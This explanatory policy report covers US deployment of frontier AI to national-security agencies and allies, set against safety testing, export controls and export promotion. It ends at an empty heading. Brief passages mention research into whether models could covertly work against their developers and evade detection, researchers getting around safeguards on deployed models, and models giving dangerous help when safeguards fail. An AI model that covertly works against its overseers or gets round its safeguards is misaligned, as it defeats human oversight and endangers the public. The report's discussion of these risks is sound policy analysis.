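# Deploying frontier AI to national-security agencies and allies, and whether it conflicts with safety review

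## What deployment, safety review and export control mean here

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, build these models, and the US government is one of their largest customers. US officials want soldiers, intelligence analysts and allied governments to have the models soon after the companies finish them. Officials also want to know beforehand what the models could do if misused. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used either of two of its model lines. Whether these aims conflict depends a good deal on the kind of deployment and the kind of test.

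### Ways of deploying a model

Deployment means making a model available for use. In a public release, anyone who signs up can use it. The model usually stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers reach it over the internet, either through an app or by having their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can watch the traffic, switch the model off, or tighten its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can recall it.

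A staged release gives the model first to a small vetted group and later to wider ones. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model this way on 26 June 2026, to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, another developer opened its newest models to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step towards broader availability. Such releases are mostly meant to give defenders time to find and patch security holes before hackers have an equally capable tool.

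On a classified network, the model runs on systems that carry secret information and are separate from the public internet. Its users are cleared staff, and the developer usually sees far less of what they ask. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovers a flaw in its safeguards after the handover therefore cannot simply push out a fix, as it could on its own servers.

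Supply to an allied government can take any of these forms, but it crosses a border. The ally may reach the model through an American cloud or install it on its own secret network, and the ally may or may not have a testing body. President Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) 150 days to study shared use of AI with selected allies. The study had to list candidate countries and propose ways to test jointly developed systems at the right level of classification.

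### Who tests, and who can stop a release

Safety review means testing a model and its safeguards to help decide whether and how to deploy it. Pre-deployment testing is the part of the review done before the model reaches its intended users.

The developer tests a model first and has the most access to it. Its staff can examine unfinished versions, the training data, the source code and the monitoring systems, and the company can withhold the model without anyone's permission. It also has a commercial interest in releasing it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026, under political pressure after several incidents with its AI agents, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work with some of the same internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, is to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions,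 and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Even thorough testing inside a company can miss problems. According to Mayer Brown's account of the public reporting, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic after a US company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on models that customers were already using.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. Its remit includes unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risk, according to the House Science Committee (2026). CAISI has agreements with five developers that let its staff test models before and after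 release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Testers with this access can run the same tests on rival companies' unreleased models, which no developer can do. They report what they find but cannot block a release, which remains the developer's decision. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that CAISI's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

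CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told AP reporters that the White House had recently become an informal second boss. The center has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed with an executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most documents about the center use the older name.

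The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, runs classified cyber tests that measure only how much a model could help a hacker. Its testers can draw on secret knowledge of how states attack networks. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of that assessment and may never learn the result. The developer can only decline to hand the model over early, which would presumably leave the NSA to test whatever version is already on the market. The agency cannot block a release based on its findings, since the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

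Last, an agency that wants to use a model has to test and authorise the system it will run. Its testers check whether the model works reliably with the agency's own data and whether the surrounding network is secure. They can catch failures that appear only in that setting, such as a model that summarises news reports well but garbles military shorthand. If they are not satisfied, the agency can refuse to use the system, but the developer can still sell the model to everybody else. More importantly for safety, a model can pass all of an agency's reliability tests and still be able to help a stranger make a weapon, because the agency was not testing for that.

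Biden's memorandum already left it to each agency to evaluate the systems it meant to use for national security, and CAISI's voluntary testing continued under Trump. The contrast that Nguyen, a former NSA official, draws between the two administrations is therefore too sharp. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which pairs his essay on the 2026 memorandum with one by Horowitz, he writes that Biden sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body on a voluntary basis, while Trump has brought testing in-house and made assurance a term of the contract.

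### Export controls

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that these rules define "export" with physical shipments and equipment on the customer's premises in mind. The definition covers chips or source code sent abroad, but it fits poorly when a server sends an answer abroad, because the software that produced the answer has not moved. BIS advised in 2014 that a company does not export software by letting users run it online without downloading it. From 2022 BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to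 China, but buyers there could generally still use such chips remotely, in data centres in other countries.

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that treated access to its models as an export. Mayer Brown calls this reading of the law novel. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled the models for all users. An export control can therefore halt a deployment, which CAISI and the NSA have no power to do with a test result.

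### Rewards, mandates and penalties

Governments also use deployment incentives, which are any actions that reward a developer for supplying a model or penalise it for withholding one. Contracts are the obvious reward, and help with foreign sales is another. The White House's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, had the Commerce Department set up a programme to promote American AI packages abroad. A mandate on government agencies also gives developers an incentive, because it creates urgent demand for their models. The 2026 memorandum requires national-security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

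The plainest example of a penalty is the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the dispute as one over permitted uses and who controls a system once it is in service. Because the dispute was not about testing, the case can prove only a limited amount about safety review.

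### US policy from 2024 to 2026

Biden called for both speed and testing in National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. He gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their public release, if the companies cooperated. The institute was to check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. It had to give developers its findings, with any appropriate fixes, before deployment. The NSA had 120 days to develop its classified cyber tests. The Department of Energy took on nuclear and radiological risk and had 30 days from receiving a model to finish a first evaluation.

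Biden's memorandum required a separate framework for agencies that used AI in national-security work. The framework was to prohibit some uses and set minimum practices for "high-impact" ones, where a model's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect security, safety or civil rights. Agencies had to weigh the benefits of such a use against its risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, train and oversee the people using it, and keep monitoring it. Each agency also needed a chief AI officer and a yearly inventory of its high-impact systems. Agencies could waive the practices for critical missions. The haste of 2026 has a precedent in the same memorandum, which set up a working group to speed up procurement and told agencies to accelerate the approval of AI for secret systems.

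On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the memorandum was based, but the memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months. On 23 July 2025 his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, in which Akin Gump counted over 100 policy directives (*White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). The plan's headings include AI adoption in the Defense Department and exports to allies, as well as stricter enforcement of export controls on computing hardware and government evaluation of frontier models. The reason for these evaluations, as quoted by MeriTalk, is that the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

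Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process in which the government gets up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before "trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access, receive it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the details in August but had still not published them in September. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, replaced Biden's memorandum. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between the two. But the Congressional Research Service sees the executive orders shifting from AI safety, meaning a model's own values and behaviour, towards AI security, meaning the protection of systems against attack.

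The order gives government testers time to examine a model before its release, and the memorandum directs agencies to deploy it without delay afterward. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, government testers work on it for 30 days, and an intelligence agency then needs 90 more for the contract, the security approval and the installation. If the agency also starts its work on 1 March, its analysts get the model 30 days sooner and the testers still have their full 30 days. If officials instead save those 30 days by cancelling the government tests, all of that testing is lost. In practice, the two processes can be harder to separate, because the same cleared engineers may have to do both jobs, or a vetted group may already be using a model while others are still testing it. When does faster deployment reduce the time available for testing?

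## The case for fast adoption by national-security agencies

Supporters of fast adoption mainly want to shorten the wait between a model's public release and its arrival on an agency's network. The developer and any outside testers have normally finished their pre-deployment testing before the release, so a shorter wait doesn't reduce their testing time, though it can leave the agency less time for its own checks.

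Supporters of fast adoption point first to rivals. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House complains that bureaucracy slowed American agencies while competitors kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. If so, American restraint does not keep AI off the battlefield, and it may give the less careful side better tools. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

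Supporters also say agencies lag behind the public. A hacker abroad can often try a new model on the day of its release, while an analyst on a classified network may wait months for it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in January 2026 that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

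Delay can also lead to deaths, because a base that waits months for permission to switch on a counter-drone system is exposed to attack in the meantime. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

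The argument from cyber defence goes further than the others, because its supporters want some defenders to have the model before its public release, when testing may still be under way. A staged release gives those defenders a head start on hackers. The head start may last only a few months, and an approval process of the same length would use it up.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

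Hegseth turned most of these arguments into orders in a six-page strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force, and he set up seven projects whose leaders report progress every month. One project, GenAI.mil, is a website meant to give three million military and civilian staff the leading commercial models at all classification levels.

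In the strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This asks for a schedule that makes such speed possible, which is slightly weaker than the mandate to deploy that GovCIO Media & Research described. But Hegseth also made 30-day deployment a primary criterion for buying future models, so a slow supplier could lose business. A developer might respond by preparing its government version before the public release, while the same engineers are finishing the safety tests.

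Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define "alignment". If he meant it in the AI safety sense, that a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, he was accepting the deployment of models that might misbehave. He may only have meant that offices should act before they all agree, since the surrounding sentences concern cycle times and adoption rates, and elsewhere in the strategy he uses "align" for keeping plans consistent with policy. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about model safety.

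Hegseth's list of "blockers" is better evidence. It includes testing and certification alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing, and he tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth gives the board no guidance on which tests to keep, so it could waive a duplicate form or a test that nobody else will run.

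Defense One (2026) notes that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, but that its emphasis on adopting commercial models quickly is much like that of the Biden administration's 2023 strategy. Hegseth's more specific instructions include adding "any lawful use" language to every AI contract within 180 days, which conflicted with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

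Five months later, Trump issued a memorandum that extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies. The White House grouped the memorandum's policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

The adoption clause requires agencies to make frontier models available "without delay". Agencies must also eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, though the memorandum largely leaves them to judge which barriers are necessary. A later clause gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can acquire the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The stated purpose is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national-security staff can use. The adaptation clause tells agencies to prefer commercial or open-source products and to build their own only where security or the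 mission requires it.

Having several suppliers protects an agency if one of them raises its prices, refuses a job or delivers a faulty model. It also requires more testing, because an agency can learn little about one company's model from testing another's.

The assurance clause bars companies from disabling or changing a fielded system without official approval. A commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that its maker might switch off halfway through. However, the clause sets no time limit for approving a repair, so an urgent safety fix could be left waiting for approval.

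To enforce this policy, the memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with it, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing arrangements or sharing threat intelligence, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the termination clause among the 90-day directives, but the memorandum sets no deadline for it.

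The conduct that would trigger the clause is harder to identify. Most of the policy imposes duties on agencies, so a company cannot easily breach it directly. Repeatedly disabling systems in the field would be an obvious candidate. Withholding a new model because it did badly in safety tests is a harder case, which the memorandum does not address.

Every AI system that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test for these qualities and for security. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it. Research into these qualities and into security is a priority, subject to funding. The memorandum also orders a plan for more computing power, which should include a test range for national-security uses of AI. None of these duties expressly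 requires an agency to check whether a model would help an outsider build a weapon.

The timetable favoured speed. The instruction to supply models "without delay" took effect on 5 June, while the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Trump also rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" at once, but the replacement policy on AI in national-security systems was not due until 3 September. An agency that adopted a new model in July had to rely on its own existing rules and tests.

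Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reads the memorandum, together with Executive Order 14409, as a turn towards caution. It cites the ban on unlawful surveillance and the power to terminate contracts, and contrasts them with Trump's earlier directives, which had no such restrictions. The surveillance ban restrains agencies, at least on paper. Officials could use the termination power against a careless supplier, but also against one they find too cautious.

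### What happened to the deadlines

The best-known document due on 3 September was a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version dates from January 2023. It makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the department develops, tests and fields autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum requires a review every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

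Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough. In a June 2026 letter, he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake (Gallego 2026). He also warned that an accident abroad could cause the United States to lose access to foreign bases, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a limited update to the directive's definitions. By early December, three months after the deadline, public reporting still gave no sign that the Pentagon had issued the revision, so the department was either late or had not made the new text public.

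Outsiders may never be able to tell whether the agencies met the deadlines for several of the other documents. One is a classified annex. The testing methods go first to White House officials, who review them before publication "where appropriate", so the agencies could have met that deadline without anyone outside government knowing.

Two related policies appeared at about the same time, though the press accounts do not link either to the memorandum. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that from 8 September, Pentagon developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-made change to a safety-critical function. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, loosened its AI directive. Its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception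 is lawful and fits government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

### Contracts and delivery

The Pentagon was already buying frontier models before the strategy. In June and July 2025 it awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That figure is a ceiling, so it is weak evidence of how much the department bought or how many people used the models.

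In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks. Accounts differ on whether seven or eight companies signed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum gives the number as eight but does not name them. It also describes the agreements as placing advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters", which is premature for any company that has not yet installed its AI.

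GenAI.mil shows how long it can take to get from announcement to use, even on an unclassified network. The site opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In January, Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks would also offer xAI's model, Grok. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models reached the site on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement about Grok and nearly two months later than OpenAI had expected for ChatGPT. Both are cleared only for sensitive unclassified work (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*).

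These dates do not show whether the Pentagon met its 30-day target, which runs from the public release of a particular model version. A supplier's first installation is likely to take longer than later updates. Still, the Pentagon will struggle to deliver each new model within a month of its release if it needs most of a year to connect a supplier.

### The steps that supporters call barriers

A supplier first needs a contract, and usually a version of its model that runs in a cloud built to government security rules. Security staff then examine the system. If they are satisfied, a senior official accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorisation to operate, the formal permission to run it on a given network. A different office or a more secret network may require another authorisation. Supporters of faster adoption want more "reciprocity", where one office accepts another's approval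 without repeating the examination.

Even an authorised model is of limited use without access to the agency's data. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate programmes and called data hoarding a national-security risk. His strategy gives offices seven days to justify refusing to share data.

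Few measurements exist of how long deployment takes. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered a single process to cut the authorisation time for tested counter-drone systems "from months to days or weeks", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days, and requesters must notify Hegseth's office if an official has not answered a request within 30 days.

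Some of these changes do not reduce safety. For example, the military services are no longer allowed to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change has created a new risk, and a second identical review would add little. The rule is harder to apply to frontier models, because a new version can behave differently from the last one in ways its maker did not plan. Arguably, every major update is a material change. An office that accepts an earlier version's approval for a new model may be relying on test results that no longer apply.

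There is also evidence that haste can cause delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in July 2026 that the Pentagon "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". To speed up delivery, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) recommends insisting more on mature technology. Its findings concern major weapons programmes, where redesigning a half-built ship or aircraft takes years. Software is easier to change, so the lesson applies only partly to AI.

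### Does earlier access help?

In the cases on record, government agencies got access to models later than the public did. The 18-month gap for GPT-4 is long in a field where developers release new models several times a year. But one old case and a few dates from GenAI.mil are not enough to establish a typical delay or to show how much of it was due to testing. If testing took only three of the 18 months, the Pentagon could cut more than a year from the delay without reducing safety testing, but if it took twelve, the Pentagon could cut at most six months.

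The claim about rivals has less public evidence. The Department of War strategy describes military AI as a race, and the White House memorandum describes competitors who press ahead, but neither names China or gives a figure for how quickly another country's forces receive new models. The classified annexes may do so. The drone war in Ukraine shows that cheap new weapons can change a conflict quickly, but it is poor evidence about frontier models because a small attack drone does not need one.

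Demand inside the Pentagon is strong. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by late September more than 2 million people had used it in a single week. These figures count users regardless of how important their tasks are, so someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as someone who finds a hidden missile site.

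The best public figures on the benefits of adoption come from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He said in November 2026 that an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He said another tool, for officials protecting the football World Cup, had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These gains are large if they hold up, but Hetrick was describing his own team's work, and MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives no error rates or comparison group.

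His examples also provide little evidence about the value of getting the newest model first. Hetrick credits the way his team worked, sitting in a tent at Fort Campbell with the people who would use the tool. The same tool might have saved nearly as many hours with a model from the previous year. The Pentagon could test this by giving some units the newest model and similar units an older one, then comparing their speed and error rates. Until then, the case for adopting AI is stronger than the case for adopting each new model within 30 days. Cyber defence may be the exception, because a slightly better model could find a vulnerability that the older one missed.

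### Finding faults through use

Supporters answer calls for more testing first by arguing that users find faults testers never thought to look for, and that an agency that waits for a perfect test learns nothing in the meantime. Hegseth built his strategy around this idea. He wants operators to try AI tools in the field, report back "within days not years" and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

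Some problems appear only when a model is used on real data. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gives a hypothetical example in the same MeriTalk article. A logistics system holds maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks it which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, and it combines the records into a list of the force's weak points, which is more sensitive than any of the original records. A reviewer who approved each set of records separately could easily miss this problem, but an alert user might notice it on the first day.

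But somebody has to watch for such faults, and the GAO found gaps in the Pentagon's plans for doing so. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, for a report of 14 October 2026. Six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo calls for "real-time monitoring". The office that helps teach staff about that memo had filled three of its 10 posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Even so, Hegseth's method depends on feedback, and three of these teams did not know whether they would collect it.

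Users are also better at finding some faults than others. An analyst will probably notice a bad summary of a report she has read, but she is less likely to notice that the model left out a report she has never seen. If a model's safeguards fail and it gives dangerous instructions to a user who wanted them, that user has no reason to report the failure. Users may not discover that a recommendation about a target was wrong until after the strike.

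The counter-drone memorandum allows a more careful form of learning through use. Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when testing points to "low or manageable risk", so that operators can start while the longer paperwork continues, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains. The approval can expire. An agency could treat frontier models the same way, permitting drafting and translation early and waiting longer to permit anything that helps to choose targets.

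## The case for supplying allies widely

People who want American agencies to get frontier models quickly often want allied governments to have them too, and they tend to give several reasons without separating them. In one sentence of the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), President Trump says he wants other countries to adopt American AI and American standards, both to strengthen ties with allies and to secure "our continued technological dominance". Supporters often add a third aim, defending shared networks. The three aims call for supplying different countries, and only network defence depends much on getting a new model within weeks.

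### The market argument

Countries that build on American chips, clouds and models will be less likely to build on Chinese ones. A ministry that adopts one company's cloud trains its staff to use it, stores its records there and writes its own software to fit. Changing supplier later means redoing much of that work. The Washington Examiner commentary *America has a plan to win the AI export race* adds that the "governance assumptions" in the original design of Chinese platforms tend to outlast the contract.

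The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the argument to the Commerce Department in December 2025. Its *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) says the United States has worked much harder at advancing AI than at spreading it. Huawei and Alibaba have marketed "AI in a box", which they claim combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models. A government with few engineers might prefer that to a better model that it would have to build a system around. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said in July 2026 that "this is a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

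The market argument is a good reason to sell abroad but a weak reason to hurry any particular release. A country choosing a cloud supplier for ten years is unlikely to switch to Huawei because a safety test delayed one new model by a month. It can sign the contract, start with last year's model and update later. The argument also applies to countries that aren't allies but might otherwise buy from China.

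### The collective-defence argument

Allies share networks and secrets, so an intruder who gets into the least secure member's systems can harm the others. For example, a hacker who steals an official's password at a small country's defence ministry may be able to read plans that larger allies sent there, however well those allies guard their own computers.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues that NATO's cyber defenders should have tools to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Dylan Browne, who runs the NATO Communications and Information Agency, calls the new models "a generational leap in cyber security", as Yeni Şafak reports. Baker's company sells the tools, but Browne is a customer who has to defend NATO's networks.

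Time matters more here than in the market argument. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, tells defenders in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that "the race is about speed of adoption", because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are catching up with the most advanced ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, expects that they may reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). An ally that waits a year for a restricted model could therefore lose its whole head start on hackers. ENISA (2026) would also extend help beyond governments to small and medium-sized firms, which may need support to get the latest models.

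However, only one person needs to find a given flaw in widely used software. If Polish researchers find a hole in a router, every ally can install the manufacturer's fix once it is published, even those that have never used the model. A few skilled agencies with early access could therefore protect many countries. An ally needs its own access mainly for software it wrote and for networks that only its staff may inspect. The collective-defence argument thus favours a staged release to vetted defenders over supplying everyone at once.

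### The coalition argument

Allies that use the same AI model can set common rules for it. Two armies can agree, for example, on how to test it, what records to keep and which decisions need a human's approval. They would find this harder if each used a system that the other could not examine. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues more broadly that American standards for developing and using AI will spread with American technology.

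*American AI Exports Program* (2025), a public comment from another think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, begins with the market argument that exports could help the United States "cement its lead over China". It also calls for partnerships with Ukrainian firms, whose AI systems have been used in war, so that American forces can learn from them.

The coalition argument works only if the exporter has rules to share. A buyer may adopt agreed safety tests that come with a model, but if the model comes only with rules about passwords and encryption, the buyer adopts only those. People who make this argument therefore have a reason to want more safety review and should care what Washington requires of its exporters.

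### The American AI Exports Program

Under the American SI (super intelligence) Exports Program, formerly the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department selects consortia of companies and promotes their products to foreign buyers.

A "full-stack" package has five layers, which the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) defines:

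- chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or defence

A "pre-set" consortium must offer all five layers continuously, but it can apply without a buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires.

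An American company with experience abroad, the "anchor member", submits the proposal. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The department can make an exception for a friendly country's own industry, so a French company could supply the model in a package for France but not in one for Germany. The department excludes models from companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

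The Commerce Secretary decides whether to approve a package after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Approval brings help with selling but doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. American commercial diplomats offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The administration also wants agencies including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, which lend to or invest in foreign projects, to help close deals, as *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains.

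#### Approvals by December 2026

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI* (2026). Fogel said this was three times as many as the department had expected, and officials warned in July that they had too few staff. The department had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, which would have put the last decisions in mid-September. It announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November, though it may have told some applicants earlier.

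Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia. They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Salesforce leads another consortium, and its package runs Salesforce's own models and other companies' models on its cloud. These firms mainly sell software and cloud services, so a foreign government that buys a package may get a frontier model from a company that did not build it.

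The department approves packages rather than countries, and each applicant must name its target markets. Press accounts of the November list identify the companies but not the destinations. Applications for on-demand deals opened only on 30 November, so the department had little time to approve one by December.

A similar large deal from the same month seems to be separate from the exports programme. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. A Qatari state company would get up to 100,000 of them, and American companies would run the rest in data centres there. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not mention the programme, and its conditions concern who can access the chips and who the customers are.

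#### Whether approval depends on model safety

No step of the approval process expressly requires officials to assess whether the model is safe. Officials consider whether a proposal meets the programme's requirements, advances the order's goals, protects national security and follows cybersecurity standards. The standards named in the International Trade Administration's notice cover keeping intruders out of computer systems. An applicant does not have to show that anyone has tested whether the model could help build a biological weapon, or that CAISI has examined it. Officials could raise such questions under "other risk-mitigation considerations", but they do not have to.

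Updates widen this gap. A pre-set package is a standing offer, and the notice does not require a new review when a developer replaces the model in the package. A company could get approval in November with a weak model and supply a far more capable one in the spring.

The programme does not shorten a developer's own safety tests, however, and the department had months to examine packages that might stay on offer for years. The department could ask each anchor member which tests the model had passed and who had run them, which would add little to a 60-day review. The government currently rewards a company for exporting a model whether or not it was well tested.

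The programme may also support the market argument less than its backers hope. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have sold its cloud to a foreign ministry without help, the programme did not take that sale from Huawei. The department's criteria favour markets where American support could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. The programme's results will be easier to judge once the department reports which buyers had a serious Chinese offer.

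### What allied deployment has produced

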